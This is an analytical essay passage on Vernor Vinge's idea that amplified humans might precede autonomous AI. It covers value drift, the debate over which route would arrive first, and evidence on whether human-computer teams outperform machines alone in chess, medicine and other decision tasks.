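Vinge thought the separate self might disappear as well, once minds could merge and grow or shrink to suit the problem. He concluded that the era would not fit classical ideas of good and evil, which assume isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

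Promises illustrate how this safeguard could fail. A woman might promise to look after her unamplified brother, then merge much of her memory and judgement with those of forty strangers. The resulting mind would remember the promise, along with thousands of others that may conflict with it. If that mind later divided into five, it is unclear which of them, if any, would owe the brother anything.

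Vinge expected some kind of ethics to survive. One possibility he mentioned was a set of rules that distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Such rules would disadvantage people who stayed unaltered, because conversation carries at most about 45 bits of words per second, which would make them about as foreign to a linked mind as anyone could be. He also wrote that much of what we value need never be lost, such as knowledge, memory and thought. He did not list affection or fairness, which matter much more than knowledge to the argument from human motives.

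### Bacteria and corporations

In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, Vinge (1996) tried to show that a world without fixed selves need not be cruel. He wrote the essay for the British national science-fiction convention, whose theme was evolution. He argued that people find evolution frightening because they picture animals, which have a sharp boundary between themselves and others. In that picture, one animal succeeds at another's expense, and the loser dies.

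Bacteria work differently because they can pass genes directly to one another, even between very different types. They compete and eat one another, but losers as well as winners often contribute genes to later solutions. Vinge compared them to a library holding some four billion years of solutions. When oxygen poisoned the open surface of the Earth almost two billion years ago, the bacteria that could not tolerate it retreated to other places and kept their methods. Bacteria also draw on this library when they become resistant to an antibiotic.

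Business corporations were his other example. They compete mainly through knowledge. When one fails, its knowledge can survive elsewhere, and very few of the people involved die. Corporations can also merge, divide and change size in ways that bacteria cannot.

Vinge imagined a similar future for minds, in a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Large minds would form to work on a hard problem and then break up into smaller ones, some perhaps no larger than a human. Competition would be less deadly, and the losers would continue to take part. He admitted that the loss of a persistent self would still be frightening, but concluded that this "need not be a cruel world".

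The comparison is more reassuring about knowledge than about those who hold it. A gene may survive for a billion years in other cells, but the cell that lost the competition is dead. When a company fails, others buy its patents, but its staff lose their jobs. The staff usually recover because they have lives outside the company and are protected by courts and welfare systems. A mind that existed only as part of a network would have no outside life to fall back on. People who never joined would have even less to rely on, since their knowledge would soon be out of date and the network would have little reason to keep them involved.

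The essay also gives no reason to prefer IA, and is better read as a defence of the Singularity in general. Vinge was describing the time when "machines move beyond our grasp", and he based his reassurance on low barriers between minds, whatever those minds were made of. If he was right, a network of machines could be just as mild as a network of amplified people.

### Stopping before values drift

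Recent supporters of amplification mostly deal with value drift by proposing to stop early. In 2024, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* described value drift as producing a human-like mind with "altered / distorted / alien values". It rated the danger much higher for brain emulation (uploading) than for methods that modify a normal brain.

Moravec and Hanson both expected uploads to keep their human motives at first, but even that may not hold. The structures beneath the brain's outer layer have a lot to do with what people value, and they are physically more varied than the outer layer, so they would take much more work to model. An emulation might therefore think well before it cared about the right things. Engineers would also fill the gaps in their model with whatever worked, whereas an ordinary person's values form during a human childhood. After that, an emulation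 could keep expanding, because no skull limits its size.

The *Overview* proposes creating many people about seven standard deviations above average in ability, and going no further because that would add unnecessary risk. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so the chance that any of the roughly eight billion people alive has reached it is under 1 per cent. The evidence that very clever people have ordinary human motives therefore comes from people below the proposed level.

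*Why would making humans smarter help?* describes a similar limit, a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people would not have to stay sane and decent while turning into minds millions of times larger. This limit answers the problem of drift well, but it abandons the strong superhumanity that Vinge expected. The case that amplified people would be safer than an autonomous AI of similar ability still holds if the amplification is modest. It is much weaker for the vast minds Vinge envisioned, because nobody can say what such a mind would care about, whether it began as a human or an AI, and a human origin long ago is weak evidence.

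*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* makes the more ambitious argument that people can observe and correct their own motives through introspection, so their values should stay more stable if that ability improves along with their intelligence. A brain interface might help by repeatedly translating its digital processing back into ordinary brain activity that the person could notice.

The post also describes a patient with a brain electrode that produced erotic pleasure when she pressed a button. She pressed it so often that she neglected all her obligations. According to the post, such cases are less worrying than they look, because someone in that state is in no condition to take over the world. Reduced sympathy for outsiders is more dangerous because it leaves a person fully capable. The post acknowledges that most people are born with some tendency to it, and that people who have recently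 gained power are bad at keeping their values stable. Introspection may not do much to cure either problem, since a person can see how little they care about strangers without wanting to care more.

One reader replied that kindness could go wrong as a mind grew. A general wish to do good might turn into a theory that the atoms in existing people would be better used for something else. The reader would look instead for someone who had kept promises that required personal sacrifice, without expecting a reward, and would want that person to make a specific commitment to the people now alive. The post's writer accepted that promise-keeping mattered, but doubted that a mind that had developed from a kind one would kill people for their atoms.

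The reader also suggested leaving an earlier version of the mind in place to examine each change and reverse it if necessary. That might work for an upload, but nobody can keep a spare copy of a living brain. The reader cited couples who stay in love as a human example of commitment that lasts through great change. But couples change together, whereas an amplified person would have to stay committed to people who could no longer follow that person's thinking.

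## Whether amplification was expected to come before autonomous AI

Amplified people could make the arrival of autonomous AI safer only if they came first. In 1993 Vinge thought they probably would, because he considered IA "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. Five years later he ranked IA joint third at best among the possible outcomes, and most later writers who compared the routes expected AI to arrive first.

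### The easier road

Vinge wrote that in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. Evolution gave people the ability to see, speak, plan and learn a new subject. An engineer who starts from a person only has to add to these abilities, rather than first work out what a person is and then build all of it from a bare computer.

He offered a precedent that he admitted was conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to more primitive life based on crystal growth, and Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms drives much of evolution. On this view, new forms of life begin as adjuncts to older ones, as computers might to people. But in Cairns-Smith's account life later continued without the crystals, which makes the precedent discouraging for anyone who wants people to remain part of the system.

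Vinge also thought that writing the software for a mind would be tricky, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably not appear until computers were substantially more powerful than the brain. IA did not have to wait for such computers because it started from the human level, as in Vinge's example of a PhD at a workstation, while AI started far below it.

This argument is about how much remains to be invented and leaves out how long each step takes. Starting with a working brain saves time only if engineers can quickly modify it or connect it to something. Similarly, adding one feature to a bank's forty-year-old payment program, which nobody fully understands and the bank cannot switch off, may take longer than writing a new program from scratch. The brain's design is much older and has no documentation, and a brain cannot be switched off either.

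The most powerful brain link on Vinge's list of projects required electrodes to be in place while an embryo's brain was forming, so nobody could judge the result until the animal had grown up. Of all the projects, he thought the Internet was moving fastest and might reach the Singularity first. A faster connection or a better archive helps millions of people at once, without surgery.

But improving the Internet makes little use of the head start that evolution gave human intelligence. It leaves the brain unchanged and improves only the machines and the network, which AI researchers can use too. The fast kinds of IA also speed up work on autonomous AI, and the kinds that do build on evolution's head start are slow.

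### The bets of September 1998

In September 1998, Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians' mailing list that enhancement had a relatively long takeoff. He was replying to Finney, who had pointed out that Vinge's earlier Singularity seemed to come from linked human minds. Yudkowsky described enhancement as a two-stage cycle in which technology makes people more intelligent and those people must then improve the technology before anyone can gain again, whereas an AI that improves itself has only one stage.

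Yudkowsky took intelligence enhancement seriously enough to write guides to doing it by brain surgery. But he thought the methods needed years of lead time and had to begin in infancy to be truly effective. He suggested that this slowness made enhancement useful to novelists. He allowed that a few enhanced specialists might write the last lines of code for an AI, but he did not think they would be the Singularity themselves.

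His objection is strong against surgery and genetic changes but weaker against software. A programmer who improves her own tools can go through both stages several times a year. But only the tools improve, so more and more of their combined ability comes from the computer.

Finney (1998) described the same shift for the world as a whole. If computing power kept growing with Moore's law, the regular doubling in what chips can do, and with the economy, computers would provide most of the combined power of people and machines within a few decades. Hanson replied that this might mean a doubling every two years, and was not sure that was fast enough for the runaway Vinge described. That rate would still give a thousandfold increase in twenty years, while the number of human brains would hardly change. Finney's calculation depends on someone giving computers problem-solving methods as good as people's,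 which nobody knew how to do.

Hanson then posted a reply from Vinge, who gave his own ranking as of 15 September while remarking that it was really foolish to bet:

1. A very hard takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning huge numbers of small networked processors and sensors built into ordinary objects.
2. No Singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software.
3. IA, tied with Stock's *Metaman*, the organism made of people and their machines.

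Vinge left his list blank from fifth place on. He did not rank AI research separately, so the list does not show that he expected it to produce a mind before anyone amplified a human one. But he ranked a sudden awakening of machinery first, and he thought failure was more likely than intelligence amplification (IA). He agreed that IA "might be slow in developing", but thought it could be explosive once it happened and might emerge unnoticed from research that seemed irrelevant to the public.

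Vinge never explained how this fitted with his claim that IA was the easier road. Possibly he still thought IA needed fewer new ideas but no longer expected it to be quick, although his safety argument depended on it being quick.

### Vinge's later expectations

When Vinge annotated the essay in 2003, he left the sentence about the easier road unchanged. He recommended watching two trends (progress with large software projects and attempts to apply biological methods to massively networked and parallel systems), but neither measures progress in amplifying human intelligence.

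In February 2007 Vinge gave a talk on what might happen if the Singularity never came. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), he began by saying that he still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome within a few decades, and that AIs would drive it, passing human ability with shocking suddenness. Vinge's own notes, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), are less definite about the route. In them he wrote that people might "create (or become)" creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect.

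Most of the talk was about a future in which nobody solves the software problem. Enormous projects keep failing, so buyers lose interest in faster computers they cannot properly use. Manufacturers slow down, and research that relied on each new generation of computers stagnates. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the Singularity had gone.

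Vinge did not expect IA to succeed simply because AI had failed. In his most hopeful version of that future, education and communication bring a long, peaceful age, and humanity becomes something greater only sometime in the next tens of thousands of years. Serious IA also needs good software and continuing research, so a failure severe enough to stop AI would probably delay IA as well.

In July 2010 Vinge told a conference of AI researchers that he thought they would achieve everything AI optimists had ever hoped for. If they did not, he expected the remaining problems to be revelations in themselves. Vinge (2010) also said that enthusiasts had concentrated for twenty years on human-centred possibilities, such as IA and uploading, which were only part of what was coming. He described the routes as advancing together and affecting one another. If that is right, there may never be a clear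 moment when one of them arrives first.

### Why others expected AI to win

Yudkowsky (2008) gave a much fuller version of his objection in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He deliberately chose an extreme case, in which someone nervous about AI wants to upload humans first and then gradually make them more intelligent. He argued that almost everything this plan needs would also help someone build an AI, and that building the AI would require less of it.

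A computer that simulates an uploaded brain has to reproduce every biological quirk that might affect thinking, which takes far more computing power than the brain has. The scanning would probably require advanced nanotechnology, which could also produce a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains combined. Researchers would have had detailed pictures of working neural circuits for years before the scans were good enough to run as simulations. To make the uploaded person smarter, they would also need to know how the brain's functions contribute to intelligence. By then, somebody would very probably have used some of this knowledge and equipment to build an AI.

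Yudkowsky compared the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747. It might be possible, but building the aircraft would be easier, and enlarging the bird would still require learning aerodynamics.

Hanson had assumed in 1994 that uploads could come first because copying a brain does not require understanding it. Yudkowsky's argument about computing power and scanning also applies to Hanson's uploads, but his argument about understanding applies only to improving them. Uploads that nobody understood could still be fast and numerous. Vinge had pointed out in 1998 that speeding them up would give only weak superhumanity. But a million fast uploaded engineers might be enough to build an AI, so the period in which uploads were the most capable minds could be short.

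Yudkowsky's main concern about enhancing living people was that the parts of the brain have adapted to work together within narrow limits. Just changing the balance of neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia. He also expected regulators to refuse permission for experiments, and he noted that even geniuses take years to learn their subjects. He had considered working on either enhancement or AI, and chose AI mainly because he did not expect powerful enhancement to arrive in time. He was not very confident of this, and wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised to be wrong.

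He was too quick to dismiss modest enhancement. He argued that raising an average person's IQ to 140 adds nothing new, since people that clever already exist and we could look for them instead. But there are not many of them, and a million more would do much more research even if none were smarter than anyone so far.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* relies on numbers of this kind when it argues that if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, people would have less motivation to build a general AI and would find the risk harder to justify publicly. But if AI arrives first, the same reasoning works against amplification, because a company that can use capable software today has little reason to wait twenty years for smarter employees.

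In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asked which methods of producing intelligence people can easily keep improving, and called these methods extendible. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all seem to be extendible. Ordinary reproduction is not, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent.

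Chalmers accepted that enhanced people might find further enhancements and so begin an intelligence explosion. But he expected that as long as they kept a biological core, its speed, and perhaps its structure, would limit them. He therefore suspected that enhancement would be "at best a first stage", after which people would either replace the biological core or design entirely new systems.

This is compatible with Vinge's original order, since amplification could still come first. Chalmers also said that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, which would have given enhancement until about 2040. He doubted that amplified people could stay ahead for long.

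In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed advantages that machines have over brains, including that their makers can copy them, edit them and give them more hardware. Each of these shortens the time between improvements. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom thought AI would plausibly be the first route to a mind far beyond the human level, although biological enhancement could produce weaker forms of superintelligence. He expected a long delay in the biological route because enhanced children have to grow up. He also thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of a brain implant from a screen and their own eyes, without surgery.

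### Ten per cent a round

Chalmers used the example of a machine that designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If every round of improvement adds 10 per cent to the last, whether it involves children, tools or machines, ability grows by a factor of 1.1ⁿ after *n* rounds. Ability therefore grows faster when the wait between rounds is shorter.

Enhanced children take about twenty years to grow up and start improving the method. New tools for adults might take two years, and new versions of a machine six months. The table gives the results after twenty years, with each starting at 1. The last column assumes that the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, as Chalmers suggested it might.

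| Route | Rounds in 20 years | Every round adds 10% | The gain halves each round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enhanced children | 1 | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| Adults with better tools | 10 | 2.6 | 1.21 |
| Machines | 40 | 45 | 1.21 |

If gains are steady, the number of rounds matters far more than the size of each one. The machines would match the adults with tools even if each half-yearly round added only 2.4 per cent, and they would match the children with about a quarter of 1 per cent per round. A single generation of children would have to be 45 times as able as its parents to match the machines.

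The result depends most on the gains staying steady. If they halve each round, no route gets much beyond 1.21, and the machines' thirty extra rounds add almost nothing. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on each increase in intelligence bringing a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he acknowledged might not happen.

The calculation also starts every route at the same level, which was far from true in 1993. If the machines start at a hundredth of human ability, they reach only 0.45 after twenty years, while the adults with tools reach 2.6. At these rates the machines would overtake the adults after about 32 years, so Vinge's head start is real but temporary. In practice it might last longer, because machines that weak could not design their own successors and people would have to. It might also end sooner, since the tools improve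 while the person using them does not.

The estimate of twenty years for a generation of children is probably too short. David Pearce is enthusiastic about biological enhancement, but he accepts in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that randomised long-term trials of radical genetic changes in humans would take decades. A careful society would want to see how the first generation turned out before trying anything stronger on the second. Bostrom reported an estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points. That is close to the 10 per cent gain in the table, but IQ ranks people against one another, so a gain in points can't be read as a percentage gain in ability.

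Six months is a reasonable figure for machines. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. But people did much of the work on these models, so their release dates do not show how quickly a machine could improve itself without human help.

### The order of arrival by late 2026

AI has advanced far faster than efforts to amplify the human brain. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI described the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), and a version in the proof-checking language Lean was ready a day after the models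 found it. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was proved with the help of AI.

AI agents have also become much better at ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), which introduced the test. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). It still fell short on more than half of the projects, so a good professional remained the safer choice for many of them.

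Nothing similar has happened to people's brains. The best speech implants are still much slower than ordinary conversation. No surgery, drug or genetic change has made a healthy person better at mathematics than the best mathematicians already were. Much stronger enhancements have been proposed but not achieved.

Yudkowsky was therefore right in 1998 about which route would be faster, and Vinge had better grounds for his doubts that year than for his confidence in 1993. But AI got ahead in a somewhat different way than either of them described. Vinge had assumed that its builders would first have to work out what humans are, but developers trained large networks on human writing and other data, and they still cannot fully explain the resulting systems. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic acknowledged in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms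 had proved difficult.

Human writing gave AI developers much of the advantage that Vinge thought belonged to IA. It records what evolved minds have noticed, argued about and worked out, and developers can use it without working on a brain directly. Much of it came from the Internet, so Vinge was partly right in guessing that the network would lead to superhuman intelligence first. Building on human abilities may well have been easier than starting without them, but AI developers could do it too.

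Yudkowsky's contrast between one stage and two also needs some revision. By late 2026, AI had not improved itself without human help. People used it to build its successors, as the figures for Claude's share of Anthropic's research suggest, and that too is a two-stage cycle. The cycle has been fast because the half that improves is software. This is closer to what Clemmensen expected in 1996, which was that a human-computer team would concentrate on improving its computer.

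### Whether people who use AI count

Amplification has arguably arrived after all, because people who use AI are amplified by it. Vinge defined IA so broadly that he would have had to agree, and a scientist with a 2026 model has far more help than the PhD with a workstation in his example. For instance, Google DeepMind's agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses in an older form of RSA encryption within weeks, according to a November 2026 report on Digg.

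A definition this broad makes the claim about order too easy to satisfy. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan argued that companies were already superintelligences because they built Boeing 747s, which no single person could fully understand. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who thought this version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago. If companies count, amplified people did come before autonomous AI, but their arrival did not settle whether AI would be safe.

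Asking what would be lost if the person left again helps to distinguish amplification from autonomous work. The experts who guided Google DeepMind's agents may have contributed a good deal. An agent that completes a freelance project by itself is working autonomously, even if a person ordered the work and will receive the money. People now use AI in both ways, often in the same office.

The more serious problem is that these people get their extra ability from AI. Vinge's safety argument depended on amplified people being ahead when autonomous machines arrived. People who rely on the latest model gain ability only when the model improves, and leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. The reply therefore supports Vinge's expectation that amplification would spread quickly, but it does not show that people would have that lead.

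Vinge's window remains open until the end of 2030, and he never tied it to one route. A child conceived at the end of 2026 will be only three years old by then, so genetic enhancement can hardly affect the outcome, and amplification within the window would have to work on adults.

AI itself might provide strong amplification. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. That progress might well include better brain interfaces or drugs that improve thinking. Strong amplification would then follow autonomous AI and depend on it, which reverses the order Vinge hoped for. Faster research would not remove every delay, since trial patients would still need time to recover and children would still need time to grow up.

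## Human and computer teams against computers alone

If adding a person always improved a machine's work, companies would have a selfish reason to keep people involved, and any added safety would cost them nothing. Frederick Brooks, who founded the computer science department at Chapel Hill in North Carolina, made a similar claim about performance, but not safety, in his 1994 lecture at the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH.

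In *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II*, the printed version of the lecture, Brooks (1996) shortened his thesis to "IA > AI". He meant that "at any given level of available systems technology", a person using a machine to amplify their intelligence can beat an AI system that imitates a mind and works alone.

Brooks's evidence was the record of AI up to then. Expert systems had become extremely hard to maintain beyond about 2,500 to 3,000 rules, because it was difficult to tell whether a new rule was consistent with the rest. AI researchers had once promised machines that think, but had begun to offer a "pilot's assistant" or a "drilling advisor" instead. This record supports a claim about the machines of 1994, but the word "any" extends Brooks's claim to every later machine, and he gave no separate argument for that.

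One argument does seem to favor teams over computers alone. The person can always follow the computer's advice, so the team need never do worse than the computer, and it will do better if the person ever improves on the advice. But the person has to know when not to override the advice.

As a test, Brooks proposed that if a computer ever beat the world chess champion, the champion should play it again with the help of a good chess tool, and he said he would bet on the team. Vinge had asked in 1993 for tournaments that admitted such teams, and he had already depicted computer-assisted chess in his novel *The Peace War* (1984).

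### Chess teams from 1997 to 2017

IBM spent years preparing its machine Deep Blue to play the chess champion, Garry Kasparov. He had easily beaten an earlier version in 1989 (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*), and he won a six-game match in 1996. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat him by 3½ points to 2½. IBM then retired the machine, so Kasparov never played against it with a computer's help.

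In June 1998, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer. Each player had an hour per game. The Independent called the match "rather pointless" and reported two wins each and two draws. Kasparov then won a play-off at fast chess without computers. The match could not test Brooks's claim because no computer played alone.

A 2005 tournament on the Playchess server tested human and computer teams against computers alone, since the rules allowed any kind of help or none. About 50 teams from twenty countries entered the qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). Two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, failed to get past the main tournament, though some people had expected them to reach the final because of their hardware. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players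 working with computers. Another was a machine playing alone, and a grandmaster with a weaker computer outclassed it.

The remaining quarter-finalist, a team called ZackS, won the tournament, beating a team of strong players 2½ to 1½ in the final. Spectators suspected that a grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, was behind the team. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) revealed that it was two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three computers and four chess programs. Some grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points above them. By the usual rating formula, a player that much weaker would expect to score about one point in 300 games.

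The result strongly supports Brooks, but it fits poorly with the idea that IA enlarges the intelligence a person already has, because the amateurs cannot have won through their own skill at chess. They seem to have been unusually good at running several programs and deciding which to trust.

Machines playing alone soon did better. In the sixth tournament of the series, a 32-processor machine playing without human help came first among 112 entrants in the main stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). But teams took the top four places in the final, as the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. He later explained that teams had a bigger advantage when every entrant played every other, because they could prepare openings for particular opponents.

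By 2014, teams of humans and computers had a small advantage over computers alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) described a tournament of 30 players who could choose before each round whether to take part themselves or let a program play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had played 96 games against unaided programs, winning 24, losing 13 and drawing 59, for 55.7 per cent of the points.

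The teams also played White more often, which is an advantage. If they had scored at the same rates with each colour but played White in exactly half the games, their share would have been about 54 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 30 rating points. The lead could also have been partly luck. If each of the 37 decisive games had been a coin toss, the teams would still have won at least 24 of them about one time in twenty.

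Nickel thought people helped by choosing promising strategies, comparing programs that disagreed and exploiting the known weaknesses of an opposing program. But they also entered wrong moves, took time to operate the computer and sometimes cut short an analysis that would have found a better move.

Trusting the programs could be a mistake too. In one game Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, which several programs rated as no better than a draw. He believed them and went into an equal endgame. While he was thinking, a different program had shown his opponent the winning idea. In later tests one leading program needed about three minutes to find the win, and another took 80 minutes to rate the check even slightly above other moves.

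In 2017 an unaided program, Zor, finished first in a $20,000 tournament, and the best team came third. A participant using the name Ozymandias calculated in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* that after 20 games Zor had 11½ points, only half a point more than several teams. Nearly nine in ten games were draws. Zor was also lucky to meet two much weaker opponents, the second of whom repeated the first one's losing moves. The tournament shows that teams no longer had a clear lead, but it does not show that programs were better without people.

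### Correspondence chess in 2025 and 2026

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to contribute, since they have days to think about a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players use computers. Jon Edwards, the American who won its 32nd world championship, insisted that players still directed their machines.

In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) gave an example from his 2017 game against the Russian champion, Evgeny Lobanov. On move 12 Edwards played a bishop move that programs rejected, because Black's replies appeared to trap a knight. Four moves later the bishop could capture a pawn beside Black's king and start a winning attack. The programs confirmed this only when he made them analyse the position after that capture. Edwards had written a book about this bishop sacrifice, so he knew of an idea the programs had missed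 and could use them to check it before he relied on it.

That was before the latest chess programs, which use neural networks. Edwards's *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) is much gloomier about them. He wrote that they had changed everything, and that the main hope left for people might be slow manoeuvring in positions with locked pawns. He had tried this in the world championship final against Sergey Osipov. Part of his plan would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50. He tried a different approach, but the game was still drawn.

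Edwards took the title on a tiebreak with two wins and fourteen draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Only 17 of the 136 games in that final had a winner, and one player lost 13 of them.

The next final, which ended in August 2025, produced 126 draws and 10 wins. Tani (2025) explained in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of a former champion during the event. The ten players who had drawn all their other games shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, so it has 105 games. Tani (2026) wrote in the following year's report that 54 per cent of those games had finished by late August, all in draws.

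Nobody won on the board in about 183 games across the two finals. If one game in 60 were decisive on average, the chance of seeing none in 183 would be under 5 per cent. The true rate of decisive games may be somewhat higher, because the first games to finish in the current final are probably those in which neither side has much chance of winning.

Draws are now so common that organisers have tried to distinguish between them. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, put the share of draws at about 98 per cent in many tournaments and announced a trial of a new scoring system, which gives three points to a player who finishes a drawn game with more material and one point to the opponent.

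These results do not directly compare teams with machines, because every game is between two people using computers. Some people thought that anyone with a laptop could draw at this level, and Edwards challenged them to prove it. But if perfect play leads to a draw, as these results suggest, even an expert cannot improve on a machine that never loses. A person may still prevent an occasional mistake or choose a more interesting opening, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this hardly improves results at the highest level.

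Better hardware may not add much either. In 2023 Edwards blamed poor Russian results mainly on sanctions that kept powerful computers out of the country, but two years later three of the ten players who shared the world title were Russian.

### When a team beats its better member

When a program recommends an answer and a person makes the decision, the person can do better than the program alone only by overruling it when it is wrong. This requires knowing something the program doesn't and recognizing when to act on it.

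Suppose a program decides whether each of 1,000 patients has a certain disease, and it gets 950 right and 50 wrong. A doctor reviews every answer. She overrules 20 of the wrong answers (40 per cent) and 95 of the right ones (10 per cent). The team therefore gets 950 + 20 − 95 = 875 patients right, so her review lowers accuracy from 95 per cent to 87.5 per cent.

In general, let *m* be the program's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that she overrules and *f* the share of its right answers that she overrules. With only two possible answers, the team's accuracy is

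*m*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *m*)*c*

This is higher than *m* only if *c*/*f* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). For a program that is right 95 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one.

The table describes a more careful doctor, who still overrules 40 per cent of the wrong answers but only 2 per cent of the right ones. She is therefore 20 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one.

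| Program alone | Ratio she must exceed | Program and doctor |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 2.3 | 80.6% |
| 90% | 9 | 92.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 95.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 97.4% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 97.9% |

Her skill is the same in every row, but she greatly improves the weakest program, makes almost no difference to the one that is right 95 per cent of the time, and harms the two best. In practice, her contribution would probably decline faster than this as the programs improve, because a better program's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot.

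The human partner could protect the team's score by intervening only when she is very sure, or by reviewing only the cases where the program is unsure. Both methods require someone to know where her judgement is better than the program's. If there are no such cases, the best she can do is approve everything, which gives the team the same score as the program alone.

### Experiments outside chess

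The largest collection of evidence on such teams comes from an earlier generation of AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The studies were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

On average, teams of humans and computers did worse than the better partner working alone. They scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would fall at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

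Teams tended to gain where people were better than the AI alone and to lose where the AI was better. Two of the experiments used programs that were right 73 per cent of the time. In one, described by Clark (2024) in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, people tried to detect fake reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone, little better than guessing, and 69 per cent with the program, so the program did better without them. In the other, people identified birds in photographs. They were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the program, so the team did better than either partner alone.

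The combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions. This makes sense because a person can keep the good parts of a draft when revising it but has to replace a yes-or-no answer entirely to overrule it.

AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern has held, teams of people and computers now do worse than computers alone at more tasks, unless people have also become better at deciding when to trust the computer.

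Later experiments suggest that this is still difficult. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) reports on the work of Alex Moehring, who gave AI to radiologists and fact-checkers with disappointing results. The fact-checkers gave the program's predictions too little weight and made less effort when those predictions were confident. Using the program's confident predictions and leaving the uncertain cases to people worked best. People then handle the cases where they are most likely to know something extra, but their share of the work shrinks as the program makes confident predictions in more cases.

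In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which some judges' decisions on cash bail came with a computer's risk assessment. The assessment did not make those decisions more accurate, but replacing the judges with the assessment or with a language model would have made them less accurate.

Brooks's thesis was about how much a person adds to a machine, and many studies of AI at work cannot test it because they leave out the machine working alone. An (2025) reviewed several of them in *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?*. Among 5,179 customer-service agents, AI help raised productivity by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent for the least skilled, which suggests that the machine was supplying much of the skill. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools, although they thought they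 had been faster.

An defends a modern version of Brooks's claim that a person working with a computer can beat a computer alone at any level of technology. An argues that as AI takes over routine tasks, the most valuable work will always lie beyond those tasks, where human expertise decides the result. The direct evidence is informal observation of roughly 10 to 20 colleagues at one software company, which An treats as a source of hypotheses rather than a test.

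AI research in late 2026 fit An's description for now, since Anthropic still needed people for the most important parts of model training and Google DeepMind still needed them for most code changes. Teams of people and machines therefore beat machines alone at some of the hardest work, even though the machines were already better than most people at many parts of it.

### "At any given level"

Brooks might well have won his bet if someone had arranged the match in 1997. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament in which much more powerful machines also competed. But his thesis covered every level of technology, and it no longer holds for top-level chess unless a draw counts as a win. Teams had a clear lead in 2005, a slight one in 2014, and no clear lead by 2017.

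The thesis is more accurate if it is limited to the period when machines are useful at a task but people can still reliably correct them. In chess, people could still help computers play better for more than a decade after Deep Blue's victory. The period could be much shorter in other fields, because AI is now improving quickly at many tasks at once.

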